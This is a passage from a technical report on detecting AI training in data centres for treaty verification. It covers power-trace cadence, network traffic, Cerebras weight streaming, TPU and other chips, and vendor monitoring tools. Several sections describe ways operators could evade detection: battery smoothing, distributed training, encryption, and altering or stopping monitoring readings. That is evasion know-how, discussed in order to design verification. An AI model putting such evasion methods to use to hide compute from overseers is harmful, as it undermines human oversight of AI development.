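The tracker detects regular schedules, which jobs other than training can also have. The researchers simulated five loads that train nothing and tested three detection rules that use more features of the power trace than the tracker's score does. Each rule flagged at least 97% of the traces from each load. One load ran complete training steps and discarded the results. The simulation gave it exactly the same power trace as training, so its result was certain in advance, but it illustrates that no analysis of a power trace can distinguish between two jobs that draw power in the same way.

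Periodic inference is the confound an inspector is most likely to meet. A company that evaluates a model on a fixed set of questions, or processes stored documents in bulk, sends equal batches through the chips one after another. The chips then compute and transfer data in step, much as they would in training. Servers that only run prefill can behave the same way under steady demand. A probe at the board can help distinguish these workloads from training, because inference has no optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp ran their inference jobs in a continuous loop, so their detector was tested on separating repeated forward passes from training, at least on one GPU.

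Power-management circuits can also cause periodic power swings. A real A100 showed a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power control. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. This frequency is at the lower end of the range that the tracker searches. The effect should matter less in a large cluster, because the control circuits of different cards are not synchronised. Their combined swing should grow with the square root of the number of cards, or 100-fold from one card to 10,000, while the swing of a synchronised training run would grow 10,000-fold.

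Gravitational-wave astronomers deal with such interference by listing the frequencies that their own instruments produce and ignoring signals there. A verifier could do the same for each facility, but it would need enough access to find out which frequencies the equipment produces when no training is running. It also could no longer flag training at any frequency on the list.

Batteries and other smoothing equipment can hide training unintentionally, since operators may install them simply to protect the grid. Placed between the chips and the meter, they can release power during each compute phase and recharge during each pause, so the meter records an almost flat load. Smoothing has to be nearly complete to defeat the tracker. In the simulations, equipment that removed half the swing lowered detection by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90 to 100% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2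 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63%. The simulations did not include equipment with enough storage to flatten the load completely, which would erase the signal.

The verifier can address this by moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the store and the chips. A meter on the store itself would also work, because a battery that cancels the step cadence has to charge and discharge at that cadence. If the batteries sit inside the racks, however, the verifier again has to install many sensors close to the chips. Moving the meter does not help when software smooths the load, as in the 100 MW cluster described earlier, because the chips then draw a steadier current. A fast probe might still detect the optimizer update in that current, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

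A facility may also have permission to run small training jobs. The tracker would find their lines too, and its score does not measure how large a run is. To determine that, the verifier needs an estimate of the energy used.

### Traffic between groups of chips

Power measurements show that many chips pause together. Traffic on the cables can show what the chips exchange during the pause, which differs greatly between training and inference.

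Scher and Thiergart calculate the network traffic from training Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model mostly on groups of 128 H100s, each of which held a copy of the weights and processed its own share of the batch. At the end of every step, each group must send its gradient and receive the average of all the groups' gradients. A gradient contains one two-byte number for each of the 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes in total. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group sends and receives about 131 gigabytes a second.

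A group of the same size that serves the model exchanges only text with the outside. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Scher and Thiergart scale up Meta's published speed for prefill and arrive at 40,000 tokens a second for 128 chips, or 85 kilobytes a second. Decode is slower and produces less traffic. The gradients take about 1.5 million times as much traffic as the tokens. These are calculations from published figures, not measurements of a real cluster, but even a hundredfold error in either traffic figure would not change the conclusion.

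Training traffic differs from inference traffic only between groups of chips, where each group holds one copy of the model. Within a group, the chips that share a large model exchange data constantly in both training and inference, so heavy traffic inside a server is little evidence of training. The verifier therefore has to know which chips share a copy. Some permitted work also sends a lot of data between groups. Loading a new model moves as many bytes as exchanging a gradient, but in one direction and not every few seconds. Images and video require more data than text. An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate machines has to send each prompt's intermediate results between them, and these are far larger than the tokens. In such cases the verifier would have to rely on timing as well as volume, because training repeats the same two-way exchange at every step.

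Training can also divide a model by layers, with the first layers in one group of chips and later layers in the next. The groups then exchange the results for each token at the boundary between layers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this takes at least 1,000 times as much traffic as the tokens themselves, a much smaller gap than for gradients. Inference on a model divided this way also sends results forward, but only training sends gradients back from the later layers to the earlier ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that network equipment could let data flow in only one direction, but it would probably have to be custom-built, and they do not know how easily an operator could get round it.

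To measure network traffic, the verifier needs a network tap, a device that records data on its way between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues propose that taps log a random sample of the contents, which trusted computers would compare with the jobs the operator has declared. The computers can't make this comparison if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key. The fastest links between accelerators also run through proprietary hardware, sometimes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware to tap all of them. Taps farther from the chips cover only part of the traffic.

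Both obstacles are less serious for the simpler test of volume. Encryption hides what the chips send but not how many bytes they send or when. The exchange of gradients between groups also crosses the longer cables between servers and racks, which are easier to reach. A device that only counts bytes would also reveal less about the operator's business, but it could not confirm that a large transfer is a gradient.

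The greatest threat to this evidence is distributed training, which aims to train one model on groups of chips with slow connections between them. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only then shares how its weights have changed. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million weights while sharing once every 500 steps. A later group got slightly worse results on a model with 1.1 billion weights when sharing every 125 steps, and worse still at every 500. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning.

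Scher and Thiergart combine the two ideas and assume a hundredfold saving from each. Multiplying these savings is a rough guess, as they acknowledge, because the results come from different kinds of training and from models far smaller than Llama. If so, a group would need to exchange about 8 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13 megabytes a second. This is 10,000 times less traffic than before, but still about 150 times more than the token traffic. It would no longer be obvious among other data centre traffic, such as model files and video, but a verifier could still notice it in a group that should exchange only text.

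Scher and Thiergart favour limits on outside links because of that remaining gap. With a cap of one megabit per second, slightly more than the tokens need, the 8-gigabyte exchange would take about 18 hours instead of ten minutes. The cap would also inconvenience honest operators, because loading Llama through it would take 75 days. They would need a faster link at agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours.

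Distributed training would weaken the signal at the power meter too. Groups that synchronise once every hundred steps can fall out of sync between those points, so some compute while others wait, which partly fills in the dips in total power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* limits its main claims to training in which all the chips stay synchronised. In a simulated run where they did not, a random forest detected all the traces, but the other two detection rules detected 59% and 47%. A probe at the board should be less affected, because in methods like DiLoCo each group still updates its own copy of the weights at every step.

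## How a wafer-scale engine trains a model, and what can be observed

In the GPU experiments, the chip that calculated the gradients also updated the weights, so a probe on its supply cable could record the update as a dip. In a Cerebras cluster, the wafer-scale engine runs the forward and backward passes, while separate servers store and update the weights. A verifier who used a GPU detector on the engine's supply cable might therefore miss the update. Because the weights are stored separately, the cluster also sends the whole model over network cables at every training step, and the verifier could measure that traffic.

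### The parts of a Cerebras cluster

The third-generation engine, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory on 46,225 square millimetres of silicon, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Together the cores can read 21 petabytes a second from this memory. Cerebras sells the engine inside a CS-3, a cabinet that also holds the power supplies and cooling. Most published accounts of training describe the previous generation, the CS-2, whose WSE-2 engine has 850,000 cores and 40 GB of memory. *DABench-LLM* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, uses the CS-2 because chip-level data for the CS-3 are not public.

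Neither engine can hold a large model during training. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur et al., 2025) puts the memory needed at 8 to 16 GB per billion weights, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 560 to 1,120 GB. Cerebras stores the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages in MemoryX, a group of servers outside the wafer. A network called SwarmX connects MemoryX to every wafer in the cluster, copies the weights to all of them and adds up the gradients that come back. Cerebras's glossary also lists CPU servers that prepare the training data and manage jobs.

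Everything that enters or leaves a wafer passes through twelve Ethernet links of 100 gigabits a second each. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation on the Cerebras Wafer Scale* (2022) describes these links on the first-generation CS-1. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the same number on the CS-3. Together they carry about 150 GB a second, a sixth of what a single recent NVIDIA GPU can exchange with neighbouring GPUs.

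### One training step

Cerebras calls its method of training large models weight streaming. At the start of a training step, a data server sends each wafer a different share of the batch. MemoryX sends out the weights of the model's first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every wafer. Each wafer runs its examples through the layer, keeps the results, and discards the weights to make room for the next layer's.

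The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. MemoryX sends each layer's weights again, because the wafers do not store them. Each wafer calculates its gradient for the layer and sends it out, and SwarmX adds the gradients together on the way, so MemoryX receives a single total. MemoryX then updates the weights and uses them for the next training step.

Public descriptions agree that the weight update runs on the servers that hold the weights, which Cerebras calls MemoryX. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) states that these servers "perform the optimizer step", and slides that Cerebras (2024) prepared for a workshop at Argonne National Laboratory include the line "Weight update occurs in MemoryX". Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) give the same account in *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale*, although they tested the CS-2's speed and did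 not check where each calculation happens. These descriptions probably all go back to Cerebras, but they are credible because the company's monitoring software reports how long the update delays the next step, and customers use this figure to diagnose slow jobs.

The one exception is an older mode called pipelined execution, in which the wafer held all the weights for the whole job, so the update presumably ran there too. Cerebras supported this mode only for models with fewer than a billion weights and dropped it from its clusters with software release 1.9. The current software places the update outside the wafer, but the chip doesn't require this, so a verifier would need to know which software a machine runs.

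### One inference request

During inference the weights stay on the wafer. Streaming Llama 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, through the Ethernet links would take almost a second per token, while Cerebras systems produce up to 2,000 tokens a second for one user. Xie and colleagues explain that the 140 GB of weights do not fit into the 44 GB of memory on one WSE-3, so Cerebras divides the model's 80 layers among four of them.

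An ordinary server receives the prompt as text and turns it into tokens. The first wafer runs the tokens through its layers and passes the results to the second, and so on to the fourth, which produces the next token of the answer. That token goes back to the first wafer and the cycle repeats. Each wafer also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them. Each CS-3 has a CPU server beside it with 6 TB of memory, where the system can move caches that do not fit on the wafer.

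In November 2026, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that the company's cloud now uses AMD GPUs for prompt processing, or prefill, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. This would help a verifier, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. If GPUs do it, the permitted work on the wafers is mainly decode.

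Decode may look different on a wafer than on a GPU, where multipliers sit idle until weights arrive from memory. Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's peak at 15.6 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations) for non-sparse arithmetic, so the engine can read more than one byte for every operation it performs. In theory, memory need not delay decode, even for a single user. Low average power, which helps to identify decode on a GPU, could therefore be a less reliable sign of it on a wafer.

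### Traffic on and off the wafer

Much of the traffic that would cross cables in a GPU cluster stays on the wafer, where a verifier cannot tap it. During training in weight-streaming mode, however, the weights and gradients have to cross the Ethernet links, where a verifier can tap them instead.

Training a model with 70 billion two-byte weights means sending 140 GB to every wafer in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. If the gradients also take two bytes each, every wafer returns 140 GB per step. In inference, Llama 70B passes 8,192 numbers per token from one wafer to the next, or about 16 KB at two bytes each. The training figures are per step and the inference figure is per token, and a training step processes millions of tokens, so a fair comparison has to be in bytes per second.

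*Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-English language models, gives figures from a real training run. The models' developers, who included Cerebras staff, trained a 70-billion-weight model on up to 64 CS-2s. They used batches of 960 sequences, or 7.9 million tokens if each sequence had the full length of 8,192 tokens. Even if all 64 machines ran at peak speed, a step would take 6.9 seconds. At that rate, each wafer would receive an average of 41 GB and send an average of 20 GB a second.

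During inference, four WSE-3s at peak speed could run at most about 450,000 tokens a second through Llama 70B, which would send at most about 7 GB a second from one wafer to the next. Serving a single user 2,000 tokens a second would send only 33 MB a second. Training therefore brings at least five times as much data into each wafer as the busiest possible inference service of this kind, if both run at the same fraction of peak speed. This ratio is much smaller than the factor of 1.5 million that Scher and Thiergart calculated for groups of GPUs. They compared gradients with text, whereas the links between wafers also carry one layer's output to the next.

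Real training traffic is probably heavier than this minimum. With 64 machines, each CS-2 processes 15 sequences of the batch. Storing only the input to each of the model's 68 layers would take about 120 GB, three times what the wafer can hold. According to *Cerebras-GPT*, the software can handle such a shortage in several ways. It can move stored results to outside servers and fetch them back for the backward pass, which adds traffic. It can process the batch in smaller portions, which should also add traffic because the weights have to come in again for each one. It can also discard some results and recalculate them, which requires more arithmetic instead.

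Inference can also produce heavy traffic. For the 70-billion-weight Jais model, the key-value cache takes about 1.9 MB per token, or 16 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. If GPUs process the prompt, they have to send its cache to the wafers before decode can start. A service that receives several long prompts a second could bring in as many bytes as training does, but it would send out far fewer unless it also moved many caches to the CPU servers.

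The pattern of traffic over time should distinguish training from inference better than its volume does. In training, weights arrive throughout each step, and gradients leave only during the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the step. The number of bytes moving in each direction stays the same from step to step, for weeks. Traffic from a service depends on when users write and how much. Processing stored documents in equal batches could also produce a regular pattern, but without an outgoing stream as large as the model. These predictions are based on the design, and nobody seems to have published a recording of the traffic.

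The links are also easier to tap than the proprietary ones between GPUs, because a CS-3 converts its signals to standard Ethernet before they leave the cabinet. A verifier can measure all traffic into and out of the wafer by counting bytes on twelve links. This works even when a single CS-3 trains alone, whereas a GPU server training alone might produce no outside traffic. Methods such as DiLoCo, which let groups of chips exchange their results less often, would not remove this traffic, because each wafer still needs the weights from MemoryX at every step.

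### Where the power dip goes

No measured power trace of a Cerebras system during training or inference seems to be public. The available figures are maximums or whole-machine ratings. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, gives 23 kilowatts as the CS-2's maximum, and Kundu and colleagues cite the same figure for the CS-3, while Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3 alone at 25 kilowatts. Zhang and colleagues measured how many examples the CS-2 processed per second and how long it took to respond, but not its power draw. The claims about power below are therefore inferences from the design and published speeds.

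The processors in MemoryX perform the weight update, so a probe on the wafer's power supply would not record it. But the probe may still record a dip in power, because the wafer has nothing to compute until the first weights of the next step arrive. This dip could be deeper than the one Gargiulo and Kulp found on a GPU, since an idle wafer should draw less power than a chip that is busy moving data.

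The wait is shorter if MemoryX can finish more of the update early. Gradients arrive from the last layer to the first, so the servers could update the later layers while the wafers are still working on the earlier ones. Only the first layer's update would then hold up the next step. Many training programs can't do this because they limit the gradient's overall size, which they can calculate only after the last part arrives.

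Cerebras's own speed tests suggest that the pause is short. If every wafer stops for a fixed time in each step, eight machines will be less than eight times as fast as one, because the calculation gets shorter and the pause does not. *Cerebras-GPT* reports that a model with 13 billion weights trained 7.84 times as fast on eight CS-2s as on one. That would allow a fixed pause of up to about 2% of the step, or some 60 milliseconds if the machines ran at peak speed. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the speed-up was only 7.1, which would allow a pause of up to 13%, but each machine also had a smaller batch in that test and may have worked less efficiently.

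A pause that takes up 2% of the time would be hard to detect from a distance. Even if the wafers drew no power while they waited, average power would fall by only 2%, whereas in the published measurements the power of GPU clusters fell by about 30% during synchronisation. The wafers pause together, so their dips add up at a facility's meter, but the regular variation in power could still be much weaker than a GPU cluster's. It would be stronger if the forward and backward passes drew different amounts of power, which only a measurement can show.

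A probe close to the wafer might also detect a faster rhythm. The wafers run one layer at a time, and in the 6.9-second step each layer would take about 34 milliseconds in the forward pass and 68 in the backward pass. If the current drops briefly between layers, it would fluctuate about 30 times a second during the forward pass and 15 times a second during the backward pass, and this pattern would repeat with each step. Inference has no backward pass, so it would not produce the slower fluctuation. These frequencies are just below the range of Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, which starts at 34 Hz, so a verifier would need a different sensor. The rhythm would be faster if the software divides the batch into smaller portions.

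Power draw may also depend on the data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the WSE-2's cores skip multiplications by zero, which saves power. The 70-billion-weight Jais model uses a function between its layers that turns many intermediate results into zeros, so it might draw less power than another model of the same size. Such differences between models could cause a detector that relies on absolute power to misclassify training as inference, or the reverse.

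Installing the sensors should be simpler than in a GPU cluster. According to Xie and colleagues, twelve power supplies in the CS-3 feed twelve boards at 50 volts, and 84 converters on the back of the wafer reduce this to about one volt. A verifier could measure the twelve 50-volt lines or the cabinet's own supply. Based on figures from Kundu and colleagues, one CS-3 draws as much power as about 18 H100s in NVIDIA's servers, so one set of sensors would cover a load that might otherwise need 18 sets.

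### A slower cadence

The tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* searches for step cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Whether a wafer-scale cluster falls within that band depends on the length of its training steps, which can be estimated from

step time = 6 × P × B / (n × F)

where P is the number of weights, B the number of tokens in a batch, n the number of machines and F the speed that each machine sustains. The factor of six stands for two operations per weight and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

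Cerebras does not publish sustained speeds in absolute terms. *Cerebras-GPT* gives the CS-2's peak as 7.5 petaFLOP/s and otherwise reports only how efficiently each run used the machines compared with a small reference run. The peak still sets a limit, because a real step cannot be shorter than one at peak speed. Applied to the two largest models in *Cerebras-GPT* and to the two batch sizes in *Jais 2*, the formula gives these limits:

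| Model | CS-2s | Tokens per batch | Shortest step | Highest cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, 6.7 billion weights | 16 | 2.1 million | 0.7 s | 1.4 Hz |
| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion weights | 12 | 2.2 million | 1.9 s | 0.52 Hz |
| Jais 2, 70 billion weights, first phase | 64 | 7.9 million | 6.9 s | 0.15 Hz |
| Jais 2, 70 billion weights, later phase | 64 | 15.7 million | 13.8 s | 0.07 Hz |

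The largest model is well below the band, and lower sustained speeds would move it further down. At half the peak, its steps would take 14 and 28 seconds. A smaller batch might still leave it below the band. With 4 million tokens per batch and an assumed 5 petaFLOP/s on each of the 64 machines, a step would take 5.3 seconds (0.19 Hz). The 13-billion-weight model would fall below the band if its machines sustained less than about 58% of their peak.

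Adding machines or using newer ones shortens the step only up to a point, because every wafer has to receive all the weights twice per step. For 70 billion weights at two bytes each, this takes at least 1.9 seconds over links of 150 GB a second, however many wafers share the batch. The run's cadence therefore cannot exceed about 0.54 Hz unless the software compresses the weights. For 405 billion weights, the limit is about 0.09 Hz.

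A verifier could adapt the tracker by lengthening its frames and recordings. One of its 16-second frames holds 16 steps at 1 Hz but only one or two steps of the large Jais run. To hold 16 steps at the cadences in the table, each frame would have to last about two to four minutes, and the five-minute recording would grow to 35 to 70 minutes. Large runs last for weeks, so the delay hardly matters. It is less certain whether a weak rhythm at these frequencies would stand out from the cooling and other equipment in the building that switches on and off within minutes.

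### Memory and the operator's own readings

Three of the nine GPU readings that Rahman and Tajdari used describe memory and have no direct counterpart on the wafer. *Efficient Algorithms for Monte Carlo Particle Transport on AI Accelerator Hardware* (2023) notes that the WSE-2 has no separate memory chips. Its 40 GB of memory are spread over the cores in pieces of 48 KB. In weight-streaming mode, the data that distinguish training from inference, namely the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, accumulate off the wafer in MemoryX.

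A verifier would therefore have to measure how much memory the servers use. Cerebras says the weights and optimizer data for training Llama 70B take up more than 1 TB, while inference needs only the 140 GB of weights, plus caches. But the CPU server beside each CS-3 can store up to 6 TB of caches, so high memory use outside the wafer is also normal in inference and is only limited evidence of training.

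Cerebras' *Cluster monitoring with Grafana* describes a dashboard that shows operators, for every job, how long each step takes and how much of that time goes to the forward and backward passes. It also shows the "cross-iteration time" between receiving the last gradient and sending the first new weights. A high value means that the optimizer is slowing the job. An inspector who saw genuine values on this dashboard could identify training without a classifier, because inference has no backward pass.

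The dashboard also shows each server's processor load, memory use and network traffic, grouped by function, so weight servers appear separately from those that supply training data. In the documentation's example, the weight servers send at most about 33 MB a second and use 5 to 7% of their processor capacity. The 41 GB a second calculated for the large Jais run would far exceed that rate even if split among dozens of servers, so the example presumably shows a small job. A verifier therefore could not set one threshold for all models.

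A newer edition of Cerebras' *Cluster monitoring with Grafana* adds temperatures, the state of each network link and error counts for every machine in the cluster, but does not mention power. Wafer and coolant temperatures would respond slowly to changes in power, so they might show whether a machine is busy but probably not when a training step ends.

Argonne's computing facility, which had two CS-2s in 2024, already lets its users view such screens through read-only dashboards, accessible only from its internal network (ALCF, *Accessing Cerebras's Internal Grafana Dashboard*). A regulator could ask for the same access. However, the operator controls the servers that supply the values and could alter them. To check the reported step times, a verifier could compare them with traffic on the Ethernet links, measured with its own equipment. The two should agree to within a fraction of a second.

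### What the machines are used for

Cerebras hardware has trained models large enough to matter for regulation. The largest model in *Cerebras-GPT* took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 16 CS-2s, more than the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require approval. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes an Arabic model also trained on 16 CS-2s. The developers used two clusters of 64 CS-2s each for its successor. The data described in *Jais 2* come to about 2.2 trillion tokens, so training the 70-billion-weight model took roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty would ban a run.

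The developers ran the last stage of that training, a form of reinforcement learning, on A100 and H100 GPUs rather than on wafers. A verifier who monitored only the Cerebras clusters would have missed that stage. The finished model now runs on Cerebras hardware again, as a public chat application.

Most of Cerebras's growth comes from inference. The Business Times' *OpenAI signs US$10 billion deal with Cerebras for AI computing* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing power, which the companies plan to build in stages through 2028. Xie and colleagues add that the contract covers inference and gives OpenAI an option on another 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI already uses the wafers to serve GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small and very fast programming model. In May 2026, the largest model in regular service on Cerebras's public cloud had 120 billion weights, far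 fewer than the leading models had.

In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras had revenue of $141.9 million from cloud and other services and $68.9 million from hardware sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours As Q4 Sales Forecast Blows Past*. These figures do not separate training from inference, though the company attributes its growth to demand for inference. They show that Cerebras increasingly operates its own machines. A regulator would often find that one company is the manufacturer, data centre operator and cloud provider, with OpenAI as its customer.

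The 750 megawatts is contracted capacity, not capacity in operation. Cerebras is behind schedule because it lacks data centres, according to *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German stock-market report. In November, CNA reported that the company did not have enough capacity for a broad launch of OpenAI's faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the full amount is built, it could power at most about 30,000 wafers at 25 kilowatts each, and fewer after accounting for cooling. Fitting sensors to all of them would take far less work than fitting the millions of sensors that NVIDIA's GPUs would need.

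## TPUs, Trainium, Ascend and inference-only chips

Wafer-scale engines are rare compared with the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million NVIDIA H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. It estimates that all of Google's AI chips, including its NVIDIA GPUs, amount to about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs therefore account for about a fifth of a world total of about 20 million.

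Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that NVIDIA accounted for over 60% of the combined computing power of chips from the five largest designers. Adding up the median estimates to September 2025 gives the other four about 36%: 17% for Google, 9% for Amazon, 6% for AMD and 3 to 4% for Huawei. AMD's chips are also GPUs, so other kinds of accelerator provided about 29% of the total. That share is growing, and was 34% for the third quarter of 2025 alone.

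These figures compare chips by their rated peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and real jobs run slower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the estimates for Amazon as the least certain. The count omits smaller designers such as Cerebras and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Huawei has a larger share in China than worldwide, and has overtaken NVIDIA there as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. But its Ascend data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

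Finding TPUs in a data center does not show whether they are being used for training or inference. Google trains its models on them, but SemiAnalysis has also compared TPU v7 with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at inference, with strong early results. Published models are not much help either. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform as of May 2026, but could count only the hardware that developers chose to disclose. Among the leading developers, it was mostly Google that had used TPUs, and Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory on record as using Ascend.

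### Chips in large synchronised clusters

TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend and Intel's Gaudi train large models much as GPUs do. Many chips split each batch and combine their gradients before the optimizer update. The main difference is how each chip receives its instructions.

A program on the host computer launches a GPU's kernels one after another, and circuits in the GPU assign pieces of each kernel to whichever units are free. For a TPU, a compiler plans the whole training step before the run begins, including the order of operations, where each intermediate result is stored in memory, and when the chip fetches each block of weights. The chip then repeats the same program for every batch. Trainium and Gaudi also rely on compiled programs. Huawei's software can compile a whole step or launch operations one at a time.

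A fixed schedule should make training steps more equal in length, which would give the power trace a sharper rhythm. But inference on these chips also uses compiled programs, and serving software often pads requests to a few standard sizes to reuse them, so each pass through the model takes about the same time. These passes usually last a fraction of a second, while a large training step takes several seconds, so the two rhythms should remain distinct in most services. On a TPU, inference that processes stored documents in large equal batches could resemble training more than it would on a GPU.

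The network between the chips also differs. Google Cloud says each TPU v7 (Ironwood) chip connects to six others in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the last chip of every row connects back to the first. Chips can add up their gradients by passing partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. In a row of 16 chips, this takes 15 passes to form the totals and another 15 to send all the totals to every chip.

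A verifier who counts bytes on these links has to know how the operator has laid out the job, because heavy traffic is a sign of training only when it runs between separate copies of the model. The chips along one axis of the torus may share a copy while those along another hold separate copies, and the cables look alike. Each Intel Gaudi chip has 24 standard Ethernet ports, so a verifier could tap its links with ordinary equipment, as with the links of a Cerebras machine.

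With all of these designs, chips still wait at the end of each training step, because each one needs the others' gradients before it can continue. This cycle of computing and waiting comes from the training method, so it should persist on any chip used to train this way.

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports that Google measured power swings of tens of megawatts in clusters running large synchronised training jobs. The power changes almost instantly, as often as every few seconds, and the swings can continue for weeks or months. Some occur when a job starts, stops or resumes. During normal running, most occur because each training step alternates between computing and network traffic.

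This is good evidence, from production machines rather than a simulation, that the step cadence is not limited to NVIDIA's hardware, but it is not enough to build a detector. Gan and Ranganathan give the swing in megawatts, not as a share of the cluster's power, so it is hard to compare with the 30% drop in the published GPU measurements. They show no inference service for comparison and do not name the cluster's chips, although the remedy they describe is for TPUs. A cycle of a few seconds is also close to the slowest that the tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* searches for, so a verifier would probably have to extend the search, as for a large Cerebras cluster.

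Google has also reduced these swings, because they can damage equipment and disturb the electricity supply. Its engineers changed the TPU compiler so that a chip's activity varies less around the points where chips wait for one another. In a test, the change cut power swings by nearly half and temperature swings at a chip's hottest spot from about 20 °C to about 10 °C. Average power rose slightly, and performance fell by less than 1%.

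A swing half as large should still be easy to detect, since a cut of that size barely affected the power tracker in simulations. I is more worrying that an operator with an ordinary motive can weaken the signal while sacrificing little, and may go further. The power trace of a TPU job also depends on the compiler version, so a software update could make a verifier's older recordings misleading.

Clusters of Trainium, Ascend and Gaudi chips should show the same cycle, judging by how they train models rather than by measured traces. Each company's compiler and power control could change how strong the swings are.

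### What the monitoring tools report

Every vendor supplies software that reports how its chips are doing. These are among the readings that an operator can obtain:

| Accelerator | Tool | Readings include |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | TPU Monitoring Library, tpu-info | Core utilisation, duty cycle, memory capacity and use, transfer delays |
| Amazon Trainium | neuron-monitor | Core utilisation, memory use on the chip and the host, execution times, errors |
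| Huawei Ascend | npu-smi | Power, temperature, core utilisation, memory use |
| Intel Gaudi | hl-smi | Power, temperature, utilisation, memory use |

The tools for Ascend and Gaudi resemble NVIDIA's, so many of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari collected have counterparts on those chips. TPU readings need more interpretation. Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* defines the duty cycle as the share of a period, normally five seconds, in which the chip was executing compiled programs. Gradient exchange is usually part of such a program, so the duty cycle should stay near 100% even when the arithmetic units are waiting. A busy inference service would also have a duty cycle near 100%.

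TensorCore utilisation, which measures how busy the part of the chip that does the arithmetic is, may be more useful. The monitoring software samples it for ten microseconds in every second, and the user can't change this rate. A single reading therefore means very little, but the 3,600 readings taken in an hour could show fairly accurately how much of the time the core spends waiting.

The order of those readings might also reveal the step cadence. A ten-microsecond sample does not blend the high and low parts of a cycle, as a meter that averages over a full second would. Samples taken once a second can track any cycle longer than two seconds, and Google's large runs appear to have cycles that long. This would need to be tested on a real TPU, because ten microseconds may capture little more than whichever operation is running.

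Trainium's execution times could be even more informative. The tool reports how long a compiled program takes to run. In training, one program may cover all or a large part of a step, so the times should be long and nearly constant. During decode, a program produces one token for each user in the batch and should finish in a small fraction of a second.

Memory readings are probably less useful for identifying training on all chips that run compiled programs. A compiler that plans the memory for an entire step in advance can reserve it all when the program loads. Memory use then rises in a single jump, as it also does in inference, rather than in the gradual climb that Rahman and Tajdari measured at the start of a GPU job. The amount of memory in use is only limited evidence of training, as on a Cerebras cluster, because key-value caches can fill the same space during inference.

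How far a verifier can trust the readings depends on how they are collected. *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a newer monitoring agent that collects them in two ways. It gets duty cycle and memory use from a local server that follows the running job. Whatever the job is doing, it reads the utilisation of the TensorCore and the memory bandwidth directly from the chip over the PCIe bus, which links the chip to its host. These direct readings should be harder for a job to influence. But the agent runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a customer with full control of that machine could presumably stop it or alter its output.

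Utilisation is a limited metric even for an operator who trusts all the data. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, studies Google's production TPUs, finds gaps in utilisation-based metrics and proposes an alternative that focuses on productive work. A chip can be fully occupied with work that contributes nothing, such as repeating steps after a failure. Utilisation alone doesn't show whether a chip is doing that, useful training or inference.

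### Dataflow chips

Chips from SambaNova, Graphcore and Tenstorrent differ more from GPUs. SambaNova's compiler assigns different operations to different parts of the chip, and data flow from one part to the next as on an assembly line. When a model is too large, the compiler divides it into sections and the chip reconfigures itself between them. Tenstorrent's chips are grids of cores that pass data over an on-chip network. Software can spread one operation over the whole grid or place successive operations on neighbouring cores. Graphcore's processor has more than a thousand cores, each with its own memory. The cores repeatedly compute, wait for one another and exchange data.

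On an assembly line, heavy matrix multiplications and lighter operations run at the same time on different examples. Power should therefore vary less during a pass than on a GPU, which alternates between them. Training still has to interrupt the flow, because the last examples of a batch must finish before the weights can change. If every stage takes equally long, then

idle share = (S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

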